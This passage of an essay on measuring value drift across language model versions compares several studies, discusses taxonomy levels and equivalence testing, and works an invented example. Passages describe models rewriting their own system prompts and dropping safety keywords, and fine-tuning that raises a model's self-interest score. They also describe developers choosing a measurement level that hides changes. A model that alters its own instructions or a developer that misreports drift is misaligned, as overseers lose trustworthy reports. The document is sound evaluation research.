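3. They marked whether each question counted for a basic value (+1), against it (−1) or not at all (0).
4. They multiplied the answers by these weights and added them up, which gave ten scores per model.

The researchers scored the human answers on the same ten values and sorted people into five groups with similar profiles, which they call archetypes. They then assigned each model the archetype closest to its own scores. The table lists four OpenAI releases from oldest to newest.

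| Model | Closest archetype | Highest value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Dynamic Challenger | Stimulation | Self-direction | Hedonism |
| GPT-4o | Dynamic Challenger | Stimulation | Universalism | Achievement |
| GPT-4.1 | Dynamic Challenger | Stimulation | Hedonism | Self-direction |
| GPT-5 | Dynamic Challenger | Stimulation | Hedonism | Universalism |

An analyst who looked only at archetypes would find no difference between the four models. Their top three values do differ, although stimulation always comes first. Comparing only GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4.1 would also be misleading, because they have the same top three values, with second and third place swapped. GPT-4o, released between them, had two different values after stimulation.

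The "Dynamic Challenger" archetype describes these models very loosely. People in that group, about 10.5% of those surveyed, score high on stimulation, power and self-direction, but none of the four models has power among its top three values. The models are also further from the average person (0.95 to 1.08 on the researchers' scale) than the archetype is (0.69). They lie outside the range of human profiles, and a model that far out can change considerably and still have the same nearest archetype.

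Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same three leading values (stimulation, achievement and conformity) in slightly different orders, but they fall into different archetypes. The archetype can therefore change when the leading values barely do, probably because a model lies near the border between two groups.

The rankings also call for caution because they do not show how far apart the scores are. Hedonism and self-direction could swap places after a very small change. Hedonism and stimulation were also among the values that the added backgrounds affected most, so a difference in their rank may come from how two models react to those backgrounds. Stimulation's score may depend on very few questions, since elsewhere in the paper it changes only in steps of 0.125, while universalism's score is not limited to such steps. One or two survey questions might therefore explain why stimulation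 always comes first.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that successive releases in a family have different value profiles, and that updates keep changing a model's values. They call the version "essential metadata in any value evaluation", which is sensible because results are hard to check without it. The evidence for continual change is weaker for the GPT models, because it consists mainly of changes in rank.

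The researchers also report that answers become more concentrated with each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-5, but their figures for recent releases do not follow that trend. The spread of GPT-5's answers was 0.150, compared with 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-4.1.

The higher-order values, which fall between these two levels, are missing. Some changes would probably disappear at that level, such as the swap between hedonism and self-direction, since self-direction belongs to openness to change and hedonism is usually closest to it. The replacement of self-direction by universalism in GPT-5's top three might still appear, because universalism belongs to self-transcendence.

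### Stances that change during training

Companies produce new versions by training, so saved copies from one training run can indicate which steps are likely to change a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues trained four small open models on two sets of example conversations and measured their stances on 11 topics. Training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, quickly made the models more neutral. For Llama-3-3B, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and nearly peaked in the first 9% of training. When trained on Alpaca, the other set, the same model became more supportive of immigration but hardly more neutral.

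The models' stances shifted toward those most common in their training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. A new set of examples chosen only to improve instruction-following can therefore change a model's stances on political questions.

The researchers then applied preference optimisation, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. They report "minimal to no" drift with the popular dataset UltraFeedback, but that description does not fit every topic. Support for climate action rose by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, the three training algorithms they compared. The rise with SimPO is larger than the 0.15 that they treat as a clear effect of Alpaca. Setting an equivalence margin in advance would have prevented them from using the same term for both 0.01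 and 0.27.

The most striking differences between topics appeared when the researchers built their own preference pairs, in which the preferred answer always opposed the topic. The table shows how Qwen3-4B's stances changed after DPO training on these pairs. The paper gives no overall figure, but each topic has 50 questions, so a simple average of the topic figures can be used.

| Topic | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
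|---|---|---|---|
| Climate action | −0.37 | +0.28 | +0.08 |
| Abortion | −0.04 | −0.58 | +0.62 |
| Death penalty | −0.01 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights | −0.45 | +0.12 | +0.33 |
| Family and relationships | +0.21 | −0.26 | +0.05 |
| Average of all 11 topics | −0.09 | −0.13 | +0.23 |

Neutrality fell by 0.13 on average, but it fell by 0.58 on abortion and rose by 0.28 on climate action, where the model mostly moved from supporting a policy to being neutral on it. Training with PPO on the same pairs changed no stance by more than 0.07 on any topic, so the algorithm mattered as much as the data.

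The average is also hard to interpret. A broad category is useful only if the topics in it express the same value. Supporting climate action and supporting the death penalty do not, so a total across topics measures how agreeable a model is.

These results describe small models and saved copies from a training run, so they do not show how much any commercial release changed. But if an analyst knows that a company has replaced its example conversations, the results give good reason to expect changes in stance and to check for them topic by topic.

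### Drift without a new release

A model can also express different values over time without being updated. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), three models played 1,238 people with backgrounds and values from the World Values Survey. Each simulated person took part in about six conversations on topics such as remote work and the retirement age, and kept a summary of earlier ones. A language model then rated each person on two five-point scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

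The researchers calculated drift in two ways from the same judgements. Under the strict rule, someone assigned traditional values counted as faithful to them only if they were leaning traditional or strongly traditional. Under the lenient rule, a balanced position also counted.

| Model | Strict drift | Lenient drift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 2.4% |

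The strict rule gives two to four times as much drift as the lenient one, although both have the same level of detail. Each reduces five positions to two groups, and they differ only in where they draw the line. A move from leaning traditional to balanced counts as drift only under the strict rule, and a move from balanced to leaning secular counts only under the lenient one. A move from strongly traditional to leaning traditional counts under neither rule. The drift rate on the full five-point scale is not reported, but it would be at least as high as both of these rates.

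Both rates may also be too low because the researchers compared each person's first two conversations with the full history, which includes those two. If someone's values changed in the third conversation and stayed changed, about a third of the history would still reflect the old values.

Across the simulated population, the values changed far more than you would expect from these rates. In the survey data, 10.3% of people were in the group with both traditional and survival values. By the end, the judge placed 18.4% there for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma. The group that was balanced on both scales shrank for every model, from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%.

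The two results are compatible because they measure change from different starting points. The drift rate starts from the values the simulated people expressed in their first two conversations, while the population figures start from the values the researchers assigned. Under the strict rule, more than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values from the outset, so most of the change happened before anyone began to measure drift. The same problem can arise with a released model if an analyst first measures it a few weeks after an update.

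The largest movement was from "traditional and balanced" to "traditional and survival", which accounted for 12.8% to 21.2% of people. An analyst who tracked only the traditional–secular scale would have missed it.

Atif and colleagues repeated the simulation with 82 people who had assigned values but no demographic details. The strict drift rate rose slightly for all three models, but the new rates represent only three, four and seven people, so the rise may be due to chance. For Gemini, the strict and lenient rates were both 4.9%, which suggests that the gap between them is not constant.

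### Words that change more than values

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and adopted it or stopped. The 54 runs used three different instructions about what to aim for.

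The amount of change measured depends heavily on how one describes the prompts. In GPT-4o's improvement runs, typically about 30% of the distinct words in each new prompt were absent from the previous one. At the keyword level, 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four core groups of words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) at some point. When the prompts were classified by meaning, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most of every model's runs, from the first prompt onwards.

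A prompt written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how the keyword method and classification by meaning can differ. After five revisions, the last four of which shortened it, the prompt read "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The keyword method recorded two losses because the keywords for helpfulness and uncertainty were gone, but the prompt still expresses honesty and curiosity. GPT-4o rarely used "honest" or "truth" and wrote about accuracy and transparency instead. The classification by meaning counts these as honesty, but the keyword list does not.

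These results still don't show that classification by meaning finds less change. Stroganov searched every adopted prompt for keywords but classified only the first and last prompt of each run by meaning, so a value that disappeared and came back would appear only in the keyword results. The keyword count also includes a loss that occurs in a single run, whereas a value counts as shared if it appears in at least five of a model's nine runs. Honesty is the only value on both the list of core keywords and the list of shared values. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would have to classify every prompt both ways and apply the same definition of a loss.

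The methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. Claude's prompts often match a safety keyword because they include a rule about avoiding harm. But the classification by meaning counts only values endorsed in the prompt, so it found safety in none of Sonnet's nine runs.

The study incidentally compares two OpenAI releases, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Both share the three core values, but acknowledging uncertainty was a value in only one of GPT-4o's nine runs and in at least six of GPT-5.1's. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, which is weak evidence given that the classification had 21 value categories. GPT-4o's prompts also put more weight on care and collaboration, and GPT-5.1's on users' autonomy. The core values look stable between these releases, while the more specific ones appear to change, at least in what the models write about themselves.

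A prompt's wording may have little effect on the model's behaviour. Stroganov generated answers with 20 of GPT-4o's prompts and with the prompts just before them, then asked GPT-4o, as judge, to choose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. In all 20 cases its choice depended on the order of the answers, so it had no reliable preference. GPT-5.1's prompts kept most of their wording from one version to the next, but the judge preferred the older prompt's answer in eight cases and the newer one's in three. The test measured quality, not values, and with only one answer from each prompt it could detect only large differences. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a change in wording as a change in behaviour.

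### Levels reported and levels missing

The table lists what each study reports and what a reader would still need.

| Study | Levels reported | Finding at each level | Missing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Ten most common values; response types | Eight of ten values shared, but transparency down 3.2 points and efficiency up 1.6; response types 2.9 points apart | Shares of the five top categories for each version |
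| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Four axes; descriptions of behaviour | 0.33 towards caution and 0.31 towards depth; more warnings and criticism | Frequencies of the 339 values for each model, which the article does not list |
| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5 | Closest archetype; ranking of basic values | Same archetype; stimulation always first, but second and third places vary | Higher-order values, and the size of the changes behind the ranks |
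| Bhatia and colleagues: copies saved during training | Stance on each of 11 topics | Large changes on some topics and small ones on others, sometimes in opposite directions | A meaningful broader grouping of the topics |
| Atif and colleagues: simulated people | Strict and lenient drift; combinations of two scales | 1.9% to 6.4% strict and 0.8% to 2.4% lenient; large changes from the assigned values | Drift on the full five-point scale |
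| Stroganov: prompts that models rewrote | Words; keyword groups; values by meaning | High turnover of words in some models; core keywords lost in 22 of 54 runs; three values shared by all models | Classification by meaning for every prompt |

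## Choosing the level that decides and reporting the result

A study may find that a model's specific values changed but its broad categories did not. A company deciding whether to release the model, or a journalist writing about it, still wants to know whether the model's values have drifted. One could decide by the broad categories, by the specific values, or by whichever level suits what people will do with the answer.

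### The case for broad categories

Broad scores are usually more reliable, and readers can take in a handful of them at once. Anthropic reduced its list to four axes because comparing thousands of values one by one "would obscure broader trends". In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, Tim ranked 3,302 values for several models and concluded that a smaller set would be easier to interpret. Merging the values further might also make them better predictors of behaviour, but the post does not test this.

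The definition of a value provides another argument. Schwartz's values apply across situations by definition, and Zhang and colleagues also define a model's values as a stable structure of preferences across diverse contexts. But when the researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict the emoji for a tweet, the models gave inconsistent answers across five attempts for over half of the tweets, even with the randomness set low. If single answers vary this much around a stable centre, only a shift in that centre should count as drift. A change confined to relationship advice would then be a change in how the model applies its values.

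This definition is a good reason to measure a value in many situations, which is different from merging it with other values. "Transparency" is at the finest level of Huang and colleagues' taxonomy, yet no other value varied less from task to task. If a new version of a model expressed less transparency in every situation, its values would have changed under Zhang and colleagues' definition, even if a rise in accuracy kept the total for epistemic values the same.

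Reliability alone isn't enough reason to choose a level, because a precise total can hide the change that matters. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it on seven dimensions of behaviour. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. The score for self-interest, which measures whether the model turns down resources and powers it does not need, fell by about 18 points. These dimensions are not value categories, but averaging over value categories can hide changes in the same way.

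The best practical argument for broad categories is that the two levels often agree. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) studies how steering a model towards one value affects its others. As a check, it calculates the effects for 56 specific Schwartz values, combines them into the ten basic values, and correlates the resulting ranking with one calculated directly from the ten. The rankings were largely stable under such checks. This agreement is reassuring about the general pattern, but one of the ten categories could still hide opposite changes in two of its specific values without lowering the correlation much.

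### The case for specific values

People use a model for particular tasks, and specific values describe how the model behaves in those tasks. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately often in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Whether the model raises healthy boundaries affects someone asking about a controlling partner, while the overall share of social values makes little difference to that person.

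Changes in one task can also be very large. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had versions of Claude review the same set of about two dozen scientific papers. When the instructions said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The gap ranged from 43 to 79 points under different instructions and system prompts, so the wording does not explain it. The study measured verdicts, not values, but it illustrates how an average over all tasks can hide a large change in one. If reviewing papers made up 0.1% of a model's use, a 79-point change in that task would move the overall average by less than 0.1 points.

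Specific labels can also reveal misuse. Huang and colleagues found possible jailbreaks through values such as "dominance", most of which appeared in about 0.01% of conversations. This is a strong reason to keep the specific labels, but a weaker one for using them to decide whether values drifted, because the researchers looked at a single sample and didn't compare model versions.

The main difficulty is that almost every update changes some specific value. If any such change counts as drift, the word no longer separates important updates from trivial ones. There is also no natural place to stop dividing values. An analyst could split "authenticity" into authenticity in advertising and authenticity in fiction, and then split those again.

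Specific values also predict behaviour better for some models than for others. Tim used the rankings to predict which of two values a model would favour on questions held back from the analysis. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. A detailed profile of o4-mini is therefore a poor guide to what it will do next, and a small change in that profile is weak evidence of value drift.

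### Letting the decision set the level

The right level depends on the question. Schwartz regarded his circle of values as a continuum that researchers can divide to suit their goal, and the same approach works for comparing model versions. The best level for a comparison is the broadest one that still shows any change that would alter the decision.

The analyst takes each broad category and asks whether anyone would act differently if one of its values replaced another. A hospital choosing a chatbot would care whether concern for patients' health had replaced respect for their wishes, so it should keep those values separate. It may not care whether "technical precision" had replaced "technical excellence", in which case it can merge them. The resulting list can be detailed in one area and broad in the rest.

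Drift is a matter of opinion only in the sense that people can disagree about which changes matter. The hospital may find drift where a software company finds none, even if they agree on every measured share. A more practical problem is that studies made for different purposes may be hard to combine. Publishing the counts for the specific values mostly solves this, because anyone can add them up into broader categories later.

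### Whether analysts can pick their answer

The more serious worry is that analysts can choose the taxonomy level that gives the result they want. A company that wants to report stable values can use five broad categories, while a critic who wants to report drift can search 3,307 individual values for one that changed.

Research on a similar choice, that of labelling model and prompt, suggests that the danger is real. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies using 18 language models and several versions of each prompt, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Choosing a convenient model and prompt could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, and hide a real effect in 98.1% of the others. Even without deliberate selection, an ordinary choice of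 set-up led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models tested. Newer models may do better, but labelling accuracy explained only a small part of the risk. In studies of value drift, researchers choose a taxonomy level as well as a model and prompt.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their set-up in advance and report every set-up they tried. An analyst should likewise register the taxonomy level in advance and report every level tried. Making the choice public before anyone sees the data shows that the analyst didn't choose the level to suit the result.

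An analyst who cannot know in advance where to look can use one set of data to choose what to test and another to test it. Kaplan chose self-interest because it had fallen by 18 points in the first run, then wrote 30 new questions about it. On those it fell by 12 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 17. The first estimate was probably too high because an analyst who picks the largest of several changes tends to pick one that chance has exaggerated. The second estimate does not have this problem and still shows a clear fall.

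Even when a developer publicly registers a level in advance, it knows what it changed in training and could choose a level at which that change will not show. It could also run the comparison privately before registering it. Reporting every level makes it much harder to hide a change through the choice of level, because readers can see what the chosen level leaves out. Private runs are difficult to prevent unless outsiders can run their own comparison.

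### Three decisions

A developer checking a new model version for unwanted changes must decide whether to release it or investigate further. Anthropic suggests measuring value profiles before and after release to flag unexpected shifts. The new version has no users before release, so the developer would have to send stored or specially written messages to both versions.

The check should be fairly detailed and tolerate some false alarms, because a false alarm takes only a few hours of reading, while a missed change may reach millions of users. The 266 categories in Huang and colleagues' taxonomy would be a reasonable primary level, together with any specific values that the developer especially wants to protect. Testing 266 unchanged categories at the 5% level would flag about 13 of them. If the developer repeats the test on fresh messages and keeps only the categories that change again in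 the same direction, about one false alarm will remain for every three releases.

A developer that publicly claims a model's character is unchanged needs to show this with equivalence tests at both levels of the taxonomy. Most people would take "character" to include how a model treats them in particular situations, so five stable categories would not justify the claim.

With 103,000 conversations per version and a margin of 3 points, a developer could hope to show equivalence across 26 or 266 categories, but not across 3,307 values, where chance alone could produce a distance of up to 6 points. Equivalence across 266 categories would support only the claim that the balance among those kinds of values has changed by less than 3 points. A developer that doesn't want to announce such a narrow result can leave out the claim about character.

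A safety team searching for rare harmful values, such as dominance or sexual exploitation, needs the finest level of the taxonomy. However, comparing frequencies will not help much. A value at 0.01% would appear in about 10 of 103,000 conversations, and even a doubling to 20 could easily be chance. The team learns more by examining the conversations themselves, where privacy rules allow, and by sampling more heavily from the tasks in which such values cluster.

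If the team also wants to know whether the problem is growing, it can put all the harmful values into one category, because a rise in any of them would call for the same response. If twenty such values each had a rate of 0.01% and appeared in separate conversations, there would be about 206 cases per version, enough to detect a rise of about 28%. Even if the team found no cases in 103,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003%, or about 300 cases in every 10 million conversations.

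### What to report

A report on a version comparison should follow seven steps:

1. Before looking at the data, write down the decision, the primary level and the equivalence margin.
2. Publish the taxonomy with a version number, and name the exact labelling model, prompt and cut-off.
3. Give the change at every level, next to the noise floor for that level.
4. Divide the change into the part between broad categories and the part within them.
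5. Name the specific values that moved, with the size of each change and its interval.
6. State whether the developer intended the change, or that this is unknown.
7. Give the model versions, their settings and the dates of the conversations.

The margin needs units, because a fall from 4% to 3% is a fall of either 1 percentage point or 25%. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recommends stating the units of every tolerance and the rule for merging items. It bases this on an audit of its own results on how language models describe the structure of prompts. Only one of seven claims and assumptions remained strongly supported, and the audit found every failure without new data.

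The taxonomy needs a version number because researchers revise their categories. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of a revision by taxonomy drift, the proportion of a fixed set of answers that change category when re-sorted under the new version. If 40 of 1,000 answers move, the revision alone could change a category's share by up to 4 percentage points. A 3-point difference between two studies that used different versions would then be weak evidence that the models differ.

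Whether a developer intended a change in values affects what people should do about it, but not whether the values drifted. If an update meant to make a model more cautious also makes it less warm, the loss of warmth is a side effect. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's values vary in ways the company "didn't deliberately choose", and hopes eventually to trace the differences to particular training decisions. The clearest evidence of intention is a list of expected changes that the developer wrote before measuring. Outside researchers seldom have such a list and should normally record the intention as "unknown".

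A model's settings can hide a change in its values. Kaplan also trained Qwen3.5-9B on advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. Their self-interest scores differed by about 1 point when the models reasoned before answering, and by 30 points when reasoning was switched off. A report that omitted this setting could accurately describe the model as stable and still mislead a company that turns reasoning off to save money.

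### How long a finding lasts

Model versions and dates are easy to leave out, but a finding reported without them can soon mislead. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), Queen and Zou tested 50 widely cited findings about language models. They repeated each one on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, fitted a trend by release date, and compared the effect the trend predicted for September 2026 with the original effect.

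| Result by September 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth or less of the original effect remained) | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references ChatGPT gave for short literature reviews were fake, while recent models rarely invent any.

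Findings about values may last somewhat longer. Many of the expired findings concerned mistakes that better models no longer make, such as miscounting letters, while those that persisted or strengthened mostly concerned preferences and judgement. But six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception, which are close to what a study of values measures, had also expired. A result about one version's values may therefore not hold for the next.

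A general finding such as "the model is losing interest in family" may be wrong after the next update, but "version 4.2 mentions family less than version 4.1 did" will remain true of those two versions. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction between historical measurements and claims about the present. In its sample of 40 publications, the newest model tested was typically about nine months old at publication. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post on Queen and Zou's study, Turner (2026) gives the example of a journal article from April 2026. It concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but all of the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

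Researchers should report when the conversations took place as well as when the study was published, so that readers can judge how current the results are. The Decoder, for example, reports that Anthropic collected the conversations for its July 2026 study over two weeks in May. Researchers should also keep the models' answers where privacy allows, because they may be unable to collect them again. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available in August 2026.

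### A worked example

An invented comparison shows what a full report might contain. A service that advises people who have inherited money is deciding whether to replace version 4.1 of a model with version 4.2. It sends the same 20,000 opening messages to both versions and gets about 80,000 value labels for each.

| Value | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for others (total) | 24.0% | 24.3% | +0.3 |
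| – care for people close to the user | 14.0% | 9.2% | −4.8 |
| – care for everyone | 10.0% | 15.1% | +5.1 |
| Knowledge (total) | 32.0% | 31.9% | −0.1 |
| – accuracy | 20.0% | 19.8% | −0.2 |
| – admitting uncertainty | 12.0% | 12.1% | +0.1 |
| Practical (total) | 44.0% | 43.8% | −0.2 |
| – efficiency | 26.0% | 25.8% | −0.2 |
| – thoroughness | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0 |

The service chose the specific values as its primary level because it would act differently if the model began steering clients away from their families. The distances below are total variation distances, and the noise floor comes from sending the messages to version 4.1 twice.

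| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to adopt version 4.2 for advice on inheritances |
| Primary level and margin | Specific values; 1 percentage point; fixed on 26 October 2026 |
| Versions and settings | 4.1 and 4.2, each by dated identifier; reasoning on; default randomness |
| Data | 20,000 identical opening messages per version, sent 2–6 November 2026 |
| Taxonomy and labeller | Taxonomy version 1.0, with 3 broad categories and 6 specific values; one labelling model for both versions; prompt published |
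| Change across broad categories | 0.3 points (noise floor 0.3); equivalent within the margin |
| Change across specific values | 5.2 points (noise floor 0.4); larger than the margin |
| Between and within categories | More than 99% of the divergence is within categories |
| Values that moved | Care for people close to the user, −4.8 points (95% interval −5.1 to −4.5); care for everyone, +5.1 points (+4.8 to +5.4) |
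| Developer's intention | Unknown; the release notes do not mention it |

The service can now decide whether the change suits its clients. It should also repeat the test with reasoning off if it plans to use the model that way.

The summary sentence needs as much care as the table, because many readers will see nothing else. The sentences below cover four possible outcomes of a comparison like this one.

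| Outcome | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Stable at both levels | "Between versions 4.1 and 4.2, the mix of values changed by less than 1 percentage point, both across the three broad categories and across the six specific values." |
| Changed only at the fine level | "The balance among the broad categories changed by less than 1 point, but care for people close to the user fell from 14.0% to 9.2% of value labels, while care for everyone rose from 10.0% to 15.1%." |
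| Changed at both levels | "Care for others rose from 24% to 30% of value labels. Care for everyone rose by 8 points, while care for people close to the user fell by 2." |
| Undetermined at the fine level | "The balance among the broad categories changed by less than 1 point. The sample was too small to show whether the specific values changed: care for people close to the user may have fallen by as much as 3 points or risen by as much as 2." |

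The first sentence is justified only if an equivalence test succeeds at both levels. The last sentence gives the range of changes that the data cannot rule out, because most readers would take "no evidence of change" to mean that nothing changed.

A press release about the invented comparison would do better with the headline "Updated chatbot puts less weight on family and more on strangers" than with "Update leaves chatbot's values unchanged". The broad categories support the second headline, but a client hoping to help a sister with her rent would get noticeably different advice after the update. "Chatbot turns against the family" would also be wrong, because care for people close to the user still makes up 9.2% of the labels, about two-thirds of its earlier share.
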